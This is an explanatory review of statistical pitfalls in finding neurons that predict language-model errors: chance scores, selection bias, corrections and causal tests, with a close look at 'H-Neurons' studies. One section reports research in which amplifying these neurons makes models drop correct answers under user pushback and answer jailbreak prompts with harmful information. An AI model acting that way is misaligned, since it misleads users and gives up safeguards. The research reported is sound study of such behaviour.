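A ranking can correctly identify neurons that contain information even if the model doesn't use that information. Antverg and Belinkov tested whether the model uses it by changing the top-ranked dimensions and letting the model continue from there. They shifted each dimension towards its average for a different attribute value, such as past instead of present tense, with larger shifts for higher-ranked dimensions. They counted a success if the model's predicted word changed only in that attribute, for example from "makes" to "made".

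For Spanish gender in layer 2 of M-BERT, the mean-difference ranking changed the output as intended in 37% of predictions by altering 50 dimensions. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 dimensions, and the Gaussian ranking 25% with 80. For English tense in the same layer, the mean-difference ranking reached 38% with 30 dimensions, the linear ranking 39% with 60, and the Gaussian ranking only 26% with 150. Although the Gaussian ranking was the best of the three at choosing small sets for prediction, it was usually the worst at choosing dimensions that changed the output as intended.

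The results also depended on how they changed the dimensions. Shifting the top 50 for Spanish gender made 49% of predictions wrong in some way, including the 37% that changed only in gender. Setting the same 50 to zero made 1% wrong, and none of those changed only in gender. A researcher who had only tried setting them to zero might have concluded that the model does not use these dimensions.

The test probably favours the mean-difference ranking, though. It shifts each dimension in proportion to the difference between class averages, which is also what this ranking ranks by, so the top-ranked dimensions move furthest. A U-shaped neuron chosen by MI would hardly move because its class averages are nearly equal, so the test could not show whether the model uses it.

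## How chance produces convincing neurons

Every ranking in the previous section covers thousands of candidates, so some unrelated neurons will score well by luck. How well they score depends on the number of candidates and questions.

### The best of 4,096 unrelated dimensions

Suppose a model gets half of n questions wrong, and a neuron fires on a random half of the questions. In a finite sample, it will fire on a share 0.5 + d of the wrong answers and 0.5 − d of the right ones, where d is a small amount of luck. Its estimated MI is then about 2d² nats. Across unrelated neurons, d follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so

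2n × MI ≈ 4nd² = (d / standard deviation of d)².

This is the square of a standard normal variable, which has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its mean is 1, so the average MI is 1/(2n) nats, which matches the bias formula for two bins.

On average, one unrelated neuron in 4,096 exceeds 13.5 on this scale. One layer of Llama2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so if all of them were independent and unrelated, the best would score about 13.5/(2n) nats. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, and under the same assumption the best would score about 21.9/(2n) nats. The table gives these scores in bits, along with the AUROC of the highest-scoring neuron, which could equally be the same distance below 0.5.

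| Questions | Best of 4,096: MI (bits) | AUROC | Best of 348,160: MI (bits) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.032 | 0.61 | 0.053 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.019 | 0.58 | 0.032 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.56 | 0.016 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.53 |

A neuron whose true firing rate is 60% on wrong answers and 40% on right ones has a mutual information of 0.029 bits. At least one unrelated neuron would probably outrank it by chance in a search of 4,096 dimensions with 300 questions, or of 348,160 neurons with 500 questions.

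The highest score a neuron would reach by chance is inversely proportional to n, the number of questions, so adding questions lowers it substantially. Searching 85 times as many neurons raises it by only about 60%. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for a modest score from a few hundred questions, but a poor explanation for a clear separation across thousands. Ji and colleagues don't say how many queries they used to rank their dimensions, so it is hard to judge whether chance could explain their result.

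The number of bins used to measure activity also affects how high unrelated dimensions score by chance. With 500 questions and ten bins, the best of 4,096 unrelated dimensions would score about 0.045 bits, more than twice the best score with two bins. The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for neurons that fire only a few times.

Real neurons are correlated, which lowers the best score expected by chance because there are fewer independent chances of a high score. If the 4,096 dimensions were 512 groups of eight identical copies, the best chance score at 500 questions would be about 0.014 bits instead of 0.019. But all eight copies in a group would have the same score, so one group could fill a top-eight list and look like eight separate confirmations. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) works out the distribution of the largest chance correlation when the candidates are themselves correlated.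 In practice, researchers can shuffle the labels to estimate the chance distribution instead.

### Why the winners shrink

Plotting the top neurons on the same questions used to select them cannot show that their association with correctness is real. Even if 4,096 independent dimensions were all unrelated to correctness, the top eight on 300 questions would have AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.61, or 0.39 to 0.41, so each plot would show some separation between wrong and right answers.

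The highest scores tend to shrink on new data even when every neuron is informative. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire on 55% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, independently of one another. In a sample of 500 questions, the luckiest neuron will seem to fire on about 62% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones. Its apparent MI is 0.041 bits, but on new questions it should drop to about 0.007, the true value for all 1,000 neurons.

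In the single-author preprint *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) measured this kind of shrinkage in Mistral-7B. Robbani looked for attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) whose outputs place demographic groups close together when those groups give similar survey answers, and scored 1,024 heads by rank correlation with the survey data for six pairs of attributes. For age and political party, the best head scored 0.74 on the data used to select it and 0.59 to 0.63 after correction for selection. For race and religion, the score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, and the choice of head changed so much between samples that Robbani calls it a lottery.

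Two methods produce the corrected scores. One selects the head on half of the demographic groups and scores it on the other half. The other selects the head using three wordings of the prompt and scores it on a fourth. The second method uses the same groups throughout, so it can't remove luck in which groups were sampled.

Searching a much smaller set, such as a model's layers, can also distort results. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, compared choosing the best layer on test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Using validation data lowered the selected layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final output when chosen on test data but did worse when chosen on validation data.

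A list of top neurons that changes with the data sample is a warning sign, though chance is only one possible cause. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the lists of the top 20 units for predicting hallucination shared only four units across cross-validation folds. The paper takes this as evidence that many units carry the signal. The L1 penalty used to rank the units can also make the ranking switch between nearly identical units when the data change slightly, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the other 16 units in each list were selected by chance.

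### Ranking inside each training fold

The simplest remedy is to rank neurons on one set of questions and test them on another. Cross-validation does this without wasting data:

1. Divide the questions into, say, five folds, keeping questions about the same passage or person together.
2. Set one fold aside and rank the neurons on the other four.
3. Train a probe on the top neurons, using the same four folds.
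4. Test the probe on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

A common mistake is to rank the neurons on all the questions and cross-validate only the probe. With 300 questions and 4,096 independent dimensions unrelated to the label, the top 20 dimensions will each appear to favour the correct label about 59% of the time, on average. A probe that took their majority vote would appear to be about 79% accurate in cross-validation but would be right half the time on new questions, because the ranking had already used the labels in every test fold.

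Derogar Odolou and colleagues avoided this mistake by selecting neurons again within each of three folds, on a dataset reserved for selection. The same rule applies to choosing the layer, the number of neurons and the number of bins. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the one with the best test score has selected on the test data, even if they chose the neurons using only the training folds.

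This procedure gives a fair estimate of how well the selected neurons together predict the label. It does not show which of them are informative, since a probe could perform well with five informative neurons and fifteen that were selected by chance.

### Shuffling the labels

To test individual neurons, a researcher can compare their scores with the best score that chance produces in the same search:

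1. Calculate the MI of every neuron with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the questions, recalculate every MI, and record only the highest.
3. Repeat B times.
4. For each neuron, count the shuffles whose highest score was at least as high as the neuron's real score.

The p-value is then

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1).

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if chance were the only explanation. Selecting neurons with p below 0.05 limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole search to 5%, provided the questions are exchangeable when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Statisticians call this controlling the family-wise error rate. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the test accounts for correlations between neurons. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), or about 0.0099 for 100 shuffles.

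Robbani ran this test by shuffling the demographic groups. The 95th percentile of the best chance correlation among 1,024 heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attribute pair. These values are very high, probably because there were only 169 groups across all six pairs. The best real head's correlation was still above chance for every pair, with p-values below 0.0005 for four pairs and 0.0025 and 0.0155 for the other two.

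Shuffling takes a lot of computation. If one MI ranking of 348,160 neurons takes about three hours, 100 shuffles would take more than 12 days on the same hardware. Estimating MI from a few bins is much faster. For each shuffle, the researcher must repeat every choice that depended on the labels, such as which layer to report. If the data contain several tokens from each answer, the researcher should shuffle whole answers rather than single tokens.

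The test also works best if all neurons have similar chance scores. If some neurons have ten bins and others have two, the ten-bin neurons will usually have the highest shuffled score, which makes the threshold needlessly strict for the two-bin neurons. Converting each neuron's MI to a p-value before taking the smallest one solves this.

The Bonferroni correction avoids shuffling by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of neurons. With 500 questions and 348,160 neurons, a neuron would need an estimated MI of about 0.040 bits to pass. The 60/40 neuron would usually fail, but with about 920 questions it would have an 80% chance of passing. If only 4,096 dimensions were tested, about 670 questions would give it the same chance.

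### A test on a model for tables

Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to a single concept. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. Their candidates were 192 dimensions at each of 12 layers, or 2,304 "neurons", and their labels were groups of diagnostic codes.

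For each concept, the researchers ranked all the neurons by mutual information. A neuron's tail probability for a concept is the fraction of neurons that score at least as high, and its surprisal is the negative logarithm of that fraction. Its selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. The researchers picked one neuron-concept pair for each of four prediction tasks, balancing surprisal and selectivity.

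| Task | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Knauer and Rodner describe the two significant results as the first evidence of such neurons in models for tables. But the tail probability depends only on a neuron's MI rank, so the top neuron always has a tail probability of 1/2,304 and a surprisal of 7.74, even if every activation is random noise.

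Knauer and Rodner's correction for multiple testing prevents the surprisal ranking from producing a significant result. With N neurons and C concepts, they take the smaller of two p-values, one for surprisal and one for selectivity, multiply it by 2NC, and cap the result at 1. The surprisal p-value is at least 1/N, which becomes at least 2C after multiplication, so the corrected value is always 1. All the significant results therefore come from selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

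The selectivity test assumes that a neuron's surprisals for different concepts are independent and that each averages 1 by chance. But the table implies that the intensive-care neuron's surprisals for all the other concepts add up to only about 2.3. The neuron ranked fifth for congenital malformations and near the bottom for almost every other concept.

That could be a neuron devoted to one concept, or a dimension that carries little information about anything and so would rank low for every concept the model represents well. If a concept is rare in the data, its MI ranking may be mostly noise, and such a dimension could rank high for it by luck more often than we would expect under the independence assumption. Transport accidents appear in three of the four results, so it would help to know how many patients had that code.

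Knauer and Rodner list the independence assumptions among their limitations. One could test the results without those assumptions by shuffling the diagnosis records across patients and repeating the search. Keeping each record intact would preserve the relationships between concepts.

### Accepting some false positives

Avoiding even one false positive can be too strict when the aim is a list of promising neurons. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. It sorts the p-values of all M neurons from smallest to largest and adjusts them. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, gives the formula for the i-th smallest:

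q(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M / j for any j ≥ i, capped at 1.

Keeping neurons with q below 0.05 limits the false discovery rate to 5%. If 100 of 4,096 dimensions pass, the weakest can have a p-value as high as about 0.0012. With 500 questions and two bins, that corresponds to an MI of about 0.015 bits, compared with 0.028 under a Bonferroni correction. About five of the 100 may be false positives.

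The 5% is an average over repeated studies, so a particular list can contain a higher share of false positives. It also applies only to the whole list, not to a subset such as the eight neurons a researcher finds easiest to interpret. The standard result covers tests that are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, and tests correlated in other ways need a stricter version.

Getting the p-values by shuffling is difficult at this scale. If only one of 348,160 neurons is informative, it needs a p-value of about 0.00000014 to pass. Estimating a p-value that small from the neuron's own shuffled scores would take about 7 million shuffles, so researchers usually need an approximation such as chi-squared.

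### Knockoff variables

Benjamini-Hochberg tests each neuron separately, so a real uncertainty neuron and its nine near-copies would all pass. The knockoff method instead looks for neurons that add information when all the others are already known. It compares each neuron with a synthetic version of itself:

1. For each neuron, generate a knockoff without using the labels. Swapping any neurons with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of the activations unchanged.
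2. Train one model, such as an L1-penalised probe, on the real neurons and the knockoffs together.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the real neuron's weight to get W.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of neurons with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is no more than the target false discovery rate.
5. Keep the neurons with W ≥ t.

If a neuron adds nothing, its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

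*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025), a preprint, applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It used Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 most active of 32,768 features and selected 129 of them at a target false discovery rate of 10%. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 features had negative scores at least as large in magnitude as the cutoff.

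The guarantee depends on the knockoffs having the right distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell-curve model of the activations, which is a poor fit for features that are usually zero. One of the top ten features was active on only 5% of the sentences. Enkhbayar also suggests that features with strongly negative W capture misleading patterns, but ordinary noise should also produce some negative values under this method.

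Near-copies are a problem for knockoffs too. In Enkhbayar's version, if any two standardised activations correlate at 0.9, every knockoff must correlate with its original at 0.8 or more. The probe then separates real neurons from their knockoffs poorly, and the method may select very few neurons. His version also needs more examples than features, so a search of 348,160 neurons would first have to discard most of them without using the test labels.

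### NeuCEPT

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) had already used knockoffs to select neurons in image classifiers in *NeuCEPT*, though Enkhbayar presents the later work as the first use of knockoffs to interpret the inside of a neural network. *NeuCEPT* starts from the objective of finding, at the last hidden layer, the set of neurons with the highest joint MI with the network's output for a chosen class. At each earlier layer, the objective is to find the set with the highest joint MI with the neurons chosen in the layer above.

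The smallest set that reaches this maximum is called a Markov blanket. Once its activations are known, the other neurons in the layer add no information. Finding the blanket exactly is impractical, and so is estimating MI for large sets of neurons. Vu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the blanket for the final output lies inside the set that the layer-by-layer search would find. NeuCEPT can therefore run knockoffs directly between each layer and the output, using MI to define the goal without having to estimate it.

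The NeuCEPT paper tested its method on networks with a known internal distinction. It trained a network to recognise individual digits, then retrained it to classify them only as even or odd. Grouping images by the activations of the selected neurons recovered the original digits well, and worked best with five groups, the number of even digits. In most tests, adding noise to the neurons NeuCEPT selected reduced accuracy more than adding noise to neurons chosen by other methods.

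The proof assumes that each layer depends only on the layer before it. That isn't true of feed-forward neurons in a language model, because each layer takes as input a hidden state that also includes the outputs of all earlier layers. The proof also assumes that the Markov blanket is unique, which fails if two neurons are exact copies, since either one could belong to it. Vu and colleagues also predict the network's own output, which its activations fully determine, but whether an answer is wrong depends partly on facts outside the model.

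### Control tasks

Antverg and Belinkov check for memorisation with a control task, in which each word gets a random label. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, along with their own measure of selectivity. This measure is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

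*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best model for the control task memorises words and guesses the most common label for new ones. A probe may therefore get a low selectivity score because it is good at memorising, even if it learned the real task from the activations.

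A control is most useful when it tests for a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would restore a correct answer when patched in. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, to measure how much position alone could explain. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this second control, with average AUROC gaps of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

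The same approach would work for uncertainty neurons. Giving every question in a dataset the same random label would show how well the selected neurons identify datasets. Shuffling right and wrong labels only within each dataset would test whether the neurons predict errors better than knowing the dataset alone.

### What the corrections leave in place

The five procedures limit different errors:

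| Procedure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Ranking inside each training fold | Inflated accuracy for the selected neurons |
| Shuffled labels with the highest score | The chance of any false positive |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | The expected share of false positives on the list |
| Knockoffs | The expected share of listed neurons that add nothing to the others |
| Control tasks | Credit for what a probe can memorise |

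None of these methods removes confounding. The neuron that fires on 90% of hard questions and 10% of easy ones has about 0.17 bits of mutual information with the model's errors, although it adds no information about them once difficulty is known. With 1,000 questions, it would score about 240 on the chi-squared scale, far above any threshold here. It would do just as well on new questions with the same mix of difficulty. Shuffling within groups of equally difficult questions would expose the confounding, but only if the researcher had measured difficulty.

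### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain areas where activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested a very large number of areas without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that research on the internals of AI models has similar problems. It demonstrates this using a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights in place of the trained ones. Several combinations of the model's activations still correlated with whether a movie review was positive, at p < 0.05 before correction, and probes did better than chance.

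The paper calls the uncorrected correlations the easy case, because a multiple-testing correction should remove them. The probes are a harder problem because their success is real, so correcting for chance won't remove it. A network with random weights still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can use these to learn that certain words are common in negative reviews.

The proposed solution is to compare the trained model with many randomised copies, using the same p-value formula as for shuffled labels. In the paper's experiment with 100 randomised copies of BERT and 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat random guessing at sentiment, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Layers that fail this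 comparison may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the representations of individual words, and random layers preserve it.

Studies of sparse autoencoders support the same conclusion. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders trained on random models often got similar interpretability scores to those trained on trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. Probes using a few features scored 0.69 with these partly random autoencoders and 0.72 with fully trained ones.

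To test uncertainty neurons, a researcher could run the same questions through a randomised copy of the model, keep the original model's right and wrong labels, and repeat the ranking. If the best neurons in the random copy predicted errors on new questions as well as the original neurons did, the original neurons might only be responding to words that appear in hard questions. This is a realistic possibility, because Ji and colleagues' probe lost little accuracy when it used another model's hidden states.

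*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparing results with those from random rotations of the hidden state. This test would suit Ji and colleagues' eight dimensions particularly well. If the best coordinates after a random rotation had equally high MI, there would be no reason to single out the original eight.

A neuron could pass all these tests and still have little effect on the model's answers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used Benjamini-Hochberg to select features associated with a model's output. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after seeing the overall results, but those results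 show the same problem. Predictions based on the observed associations got the direction of change right in 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in activations.

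## Small neuron sets that predict hallucination

The strongest recent evidence that a few neurons can signal hallucination comes from Gao and colleagues' December 2025 paper on H-Neurons. They and the researchers who tested their claim relied mainly on L1-penalised probes and did not use mutual information, so their results don't show how well an MI ranking would perform. But the checks that follow apply to any list of neurons. They test whether the neurons outperform randomly chosen ones, whether they still work on different data, and whether changing them changes the model's answers.

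### How Gao and colleagues chose H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, leaving out those it declined to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that gave the answer, because filler such as "The answer is" carries little information about whether the answer is correct.

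For every neuron and token, they calculated a score called CETT. It compares the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state with the length of the whole feed-forward output:

CETT = |z| × ‖w‖ / ‖h‖.

Here z is the neuron's activation, w is the neuron's column in the output matrix, h is the combined output of all the neurons in the layer, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron has an activation of −2 and a column of length 0.5, and the layer's output has length 20, the neuron's CETT is 0.05. A neuron with a large activation can still have a low CETT if its output weights are small.

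CETT divides the length of a neuron's contribution by the length of the layer's total output. Gao and colleagues describe this as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, but the score can exceed 1 because neurons can cancel each other out. If two neurons' contributions point in opposite directions with lengths 3 and 2, and the rest of the layer contributes nothing, the output has length 1 and the neurons score 3 and 2. CETT also measures only the size of a contribution, and even a large contribution may have no effect on the answer.

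They averaged each neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens, so each response gave two training examples. They labelled an example 1 if it came from the answer tokens of a wrong response, and 0 otherwise. (One formula in the paper reverses the labels for answer tokens, apparently a misprint.) They trained an L1-penalised probe on these examples and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons.

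The labels are meant to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim, but they may not exclude all of them. Suppose a neuron is active on every answer, right or wrong, and never on other tokens. Half of the examples that activate it have label 1, and none of the others do. Its MI with the label is 0.311 bits, and a linear probe would give it a positive weight, although it contains no information about whether an answer is wrong. Some H-Neurons could therefore be involved in stating an answer, whether or not it is wrong.

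The number of H-Neurons depends on the strength of the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the strength that maximised the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the language model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. This favours sets that the model can do without. Other choices give very different counts. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, L1 probes trained on about 21,000 medical answers per model kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons from a single layer, or 15% to 27% of it. A small set from one probe is evidence that a few neurons are enough for a certain accuracy, but it isn't a count of the neurons that carry the signal.

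### How well they predict errors

Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. In each, the H-Neurons made up less than 0.1% of all feed-forward neurons, which for Mistral-7B means at most 458 out of 458,752. The researchers made the probe's test harder than its training. They sampled only one response per test question, so the test could include questions that the model sometimes gets right, and they balanced right and wrong answers.

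On TriviaQA, the H-Neurons of Mistral-7B identified wrong answers with 78.4% accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the same number of random neurons. Selection clearly helps, but the random neurons closed about two fifths of the gap between guessing and the H-Neurons' accuracy, which is a lot for neurons chosen without using the labels.

The probes also worked on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, and on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The clearest exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented entities, where accuracy was 43.1%. That is worse than guessing if the test set was balanced like the others. If it wasn't, a badly placed cut-off could explain the low accuracy. An AUROC would help distinguish between these two cases.

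Probes trained on chat-tuned models still predicted errors when applied to the corresponding base models, with AUROCs above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. This is good evidence that the signal in these neurons predates chat tuning.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. The weights of H-Neurons changed direction less than those of other neurons during tuning, and they concluded that tuning mostly preserves H-Neurons. But a change of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one, and doubling the vector's length cuts their measure to about a quarter. CETT scores rise with the length of a neuron's output weights, and an L1 penalty favours features with large values, so the selection may favour neurons whose weights would turn little anyway. Comparing H-Neurons with other neurons of similar weight length would test this.

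### From hallucination to over-compliance

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model was answering. They expected the neurons to promote over-compliance, a tendency to go along with the user at the expense of truth or safety, and measured it in four ways:

- how often the model answers a question with a false premise without correcting it;
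- how often it adopts false information from a passage in the prompt;
- how often it abandons a correct answer after the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
- how often it gives harmful information in response to prompts designed to get round its safety training.

Amplifying the neurons generally increased compliance, and suppressing them reduced it. Gao and colleagues infer that hallucination is a form of compliance, in which the model gives an answer because the user asked for one.

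The link to compliance is interesting because it appears across four quite different tests. General damage from amplifying the neurons could explain some of the results, since a less capable model will miss more false premises, but it would not so easily explain the increase in harmful answers. A comparison with random neurons scaled by the same factors would help test this explanation, but the paper's description of its method does not include one. The results would also make sense if some H-Neurons promote answering in general, which the training labels allow.

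None of the four tests measures how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong, so an effect on compliance doesn't show that the neurons cause the errors they predict. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

### Testing the selection

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model, with 2,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. Their probes kept even fewer neurons, between two and nine. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open.

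They say these results exceed the original ones, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable. They give each AUROC's distance from 0.5, while the figures they quote from Gao and colleagues are differences in accuracy. Their labels also differ, which could make detection easier. They count a refusal as an incorrect answer, so a question the model refuses all ten times goes into the "hallucinated" class. A probe can then score well partly by recognising refusals, which are the opposite of what Gao and colleagues were looking for. On BioASQ, a probe could also score well by recognising yes/no questions, as Kossen and colleagues suspected their own probe did.

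The more useful part of the paper is a set of five diagnostics. Three of them concern the selection itself:

1. How many selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with a neuron outside the set?
2. If the probe is retrained on resampled data, how much do the selected sets overlap, as a share of all the neurons in either set?
3. How many of the selected neurons also rank at the top of a probe with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons?

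The other two compare interventions with random neurons and check whether different datasets and models give the same neurons. The table shows the first three for Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat of the experiment that selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 | Overlap after resampling | Shared with L2 ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
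| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a highly correlated partner. Cavus and colleagues conclude that L1 selection picks representatives from groups of similar neurons, so the chosen neurons predict hallucination but are not its only location.

This is probably right, but the correlations alone don't establish it. They are too high to be due to chance, since with 300 examples the best of 348,160 unrelated neurons would reach a correlation of only about 0.27. But a partner correlated at 0.7 shares only about half of a neuron's variance, and that half may have nothing to do with error. If a selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with error, a partner correlated with it at 0.7 could have any correlation with error between about −0.27 and 0.97. Retraining the probe with the partners in place of the selected neurons would show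 whether they can substitute for them. It would also help to know how many unselected neurons have such a partner, since 19 out of 22 would be unremarkable if nearly all of them do.

Low agreement in the L2 comparison adds little to the first diagnostic, because correlated neurons should produce it. If a neuron has nine near-copies, an L2 probe gives each of the ten roughly a tenth of the weight, so a less informative neuron without copies can outrank them all.

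Comparing datasets gives better evidence that entirely different neurons can predict errors on the same questions. Gemma's neuron sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, where random selection would give almost none. The sets for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the TriviaQA probe did slightly better on NQ-Open (0.721) than NQ-Open's own probe did in the same set of runs (0.702).

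Cavus and colleagues also point to a neuron in layer 16 that appears in the lists for Gemma on TriviaQA, Gemma on BioASQ and MedGemma on BioASQ. They treat it as a candidate for further tests and did not try silencing it alone. MedGemma derives from Gemma, so the neuron's appearance in both models is weaker evidence than a match between unrelated models.

### Does silencing the neurons change the answers?

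Cavus and colleagues silenced and doubled the selected neurons in two settings, using 500 questions and five random seeds. They compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Setting | Unchanged | Silenced | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

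They take this to confirm that H-Neurons have a causal effect that random neurons don't reproduce, but their figures don't support that conclusion. On TriviaQA, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and intervening on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. On BioASQ, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as intervening on the selected ones, though in the opposite direction.

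The significance tests compare the silenced model with the unchanged one, so a significant result shows only that silencing these neurons has some effect. To show that the effect is larger than that of silencing random neurons, the tests would have to compare the two directly, preferably using many random sets.

If these neurons promoted hallucination, silencing them should also have raised accuracy, but silencing them and doubling them both lowered it. One reason might be that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. The Cavus set could therefore include neurons that are more active on correct answers, and silencing these might well lower accuracy. Reporting the signs of the weights and silencing the two groups separately would show whether this is the reason.

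Two other studies found little or no effect on factual errors. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) silenced or amplified selected neurons in three models, using 200 held-out questions in each of six domains. Silencing the neurons changed the hallucination rate in the domain they were selected from by 0.19 percentage points, in the wrong direction and consistent with chance (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations had an even smaller effect.

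*Readable but Not Controllable* tested four models on four medical datasets. Intervening on the neurons associated with hallucination changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Larger interventions did no better. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, although some had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test set, which may be too few to detect a real effect.

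These results are evidence against using H-Neurons to correct ordinary factual errors. They don't contradict the original finding about compliance, which none of these studies retested. Gao and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

### Across domains, or across tasks?

Vaddi and Vaddi mainly tested whether neurons selected in one domain predict errors in another. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a probe on each of six datasets and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test datasets matched and 0.563 when they differed. They describe this as a 28% loss of discriminative power, but the probes' average advantage over chance (0.5) fell by 78%.

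Gao and colleagues selected their neurons on TriviaQA, so the TriviaQA probe is the most relevant. The table compares it with the probe trained on each dataset, averaged over the five models.

| Domain | What the model has to do | Own probe | TriviaQA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Choose a case's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
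| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a sentence | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Science | Answer four-way multiple-choice questions | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Ethics | Judge whether an action is wrong | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Say whether code has a vulnerability | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Vaddi and Vaddi call all errors on these tasks hallucinations, but the term fits several of the tasks poorly. A model that labels a neutral sentence about a company's profits "positive" has misread the text rather than invented a fact. In the ethics task, a wrong answer is one that disagrees with a common moral judgement. A monitor might usefully catch these errors, but there is no particular reason to expect a neuron that detects missing knowledge to respond to them.

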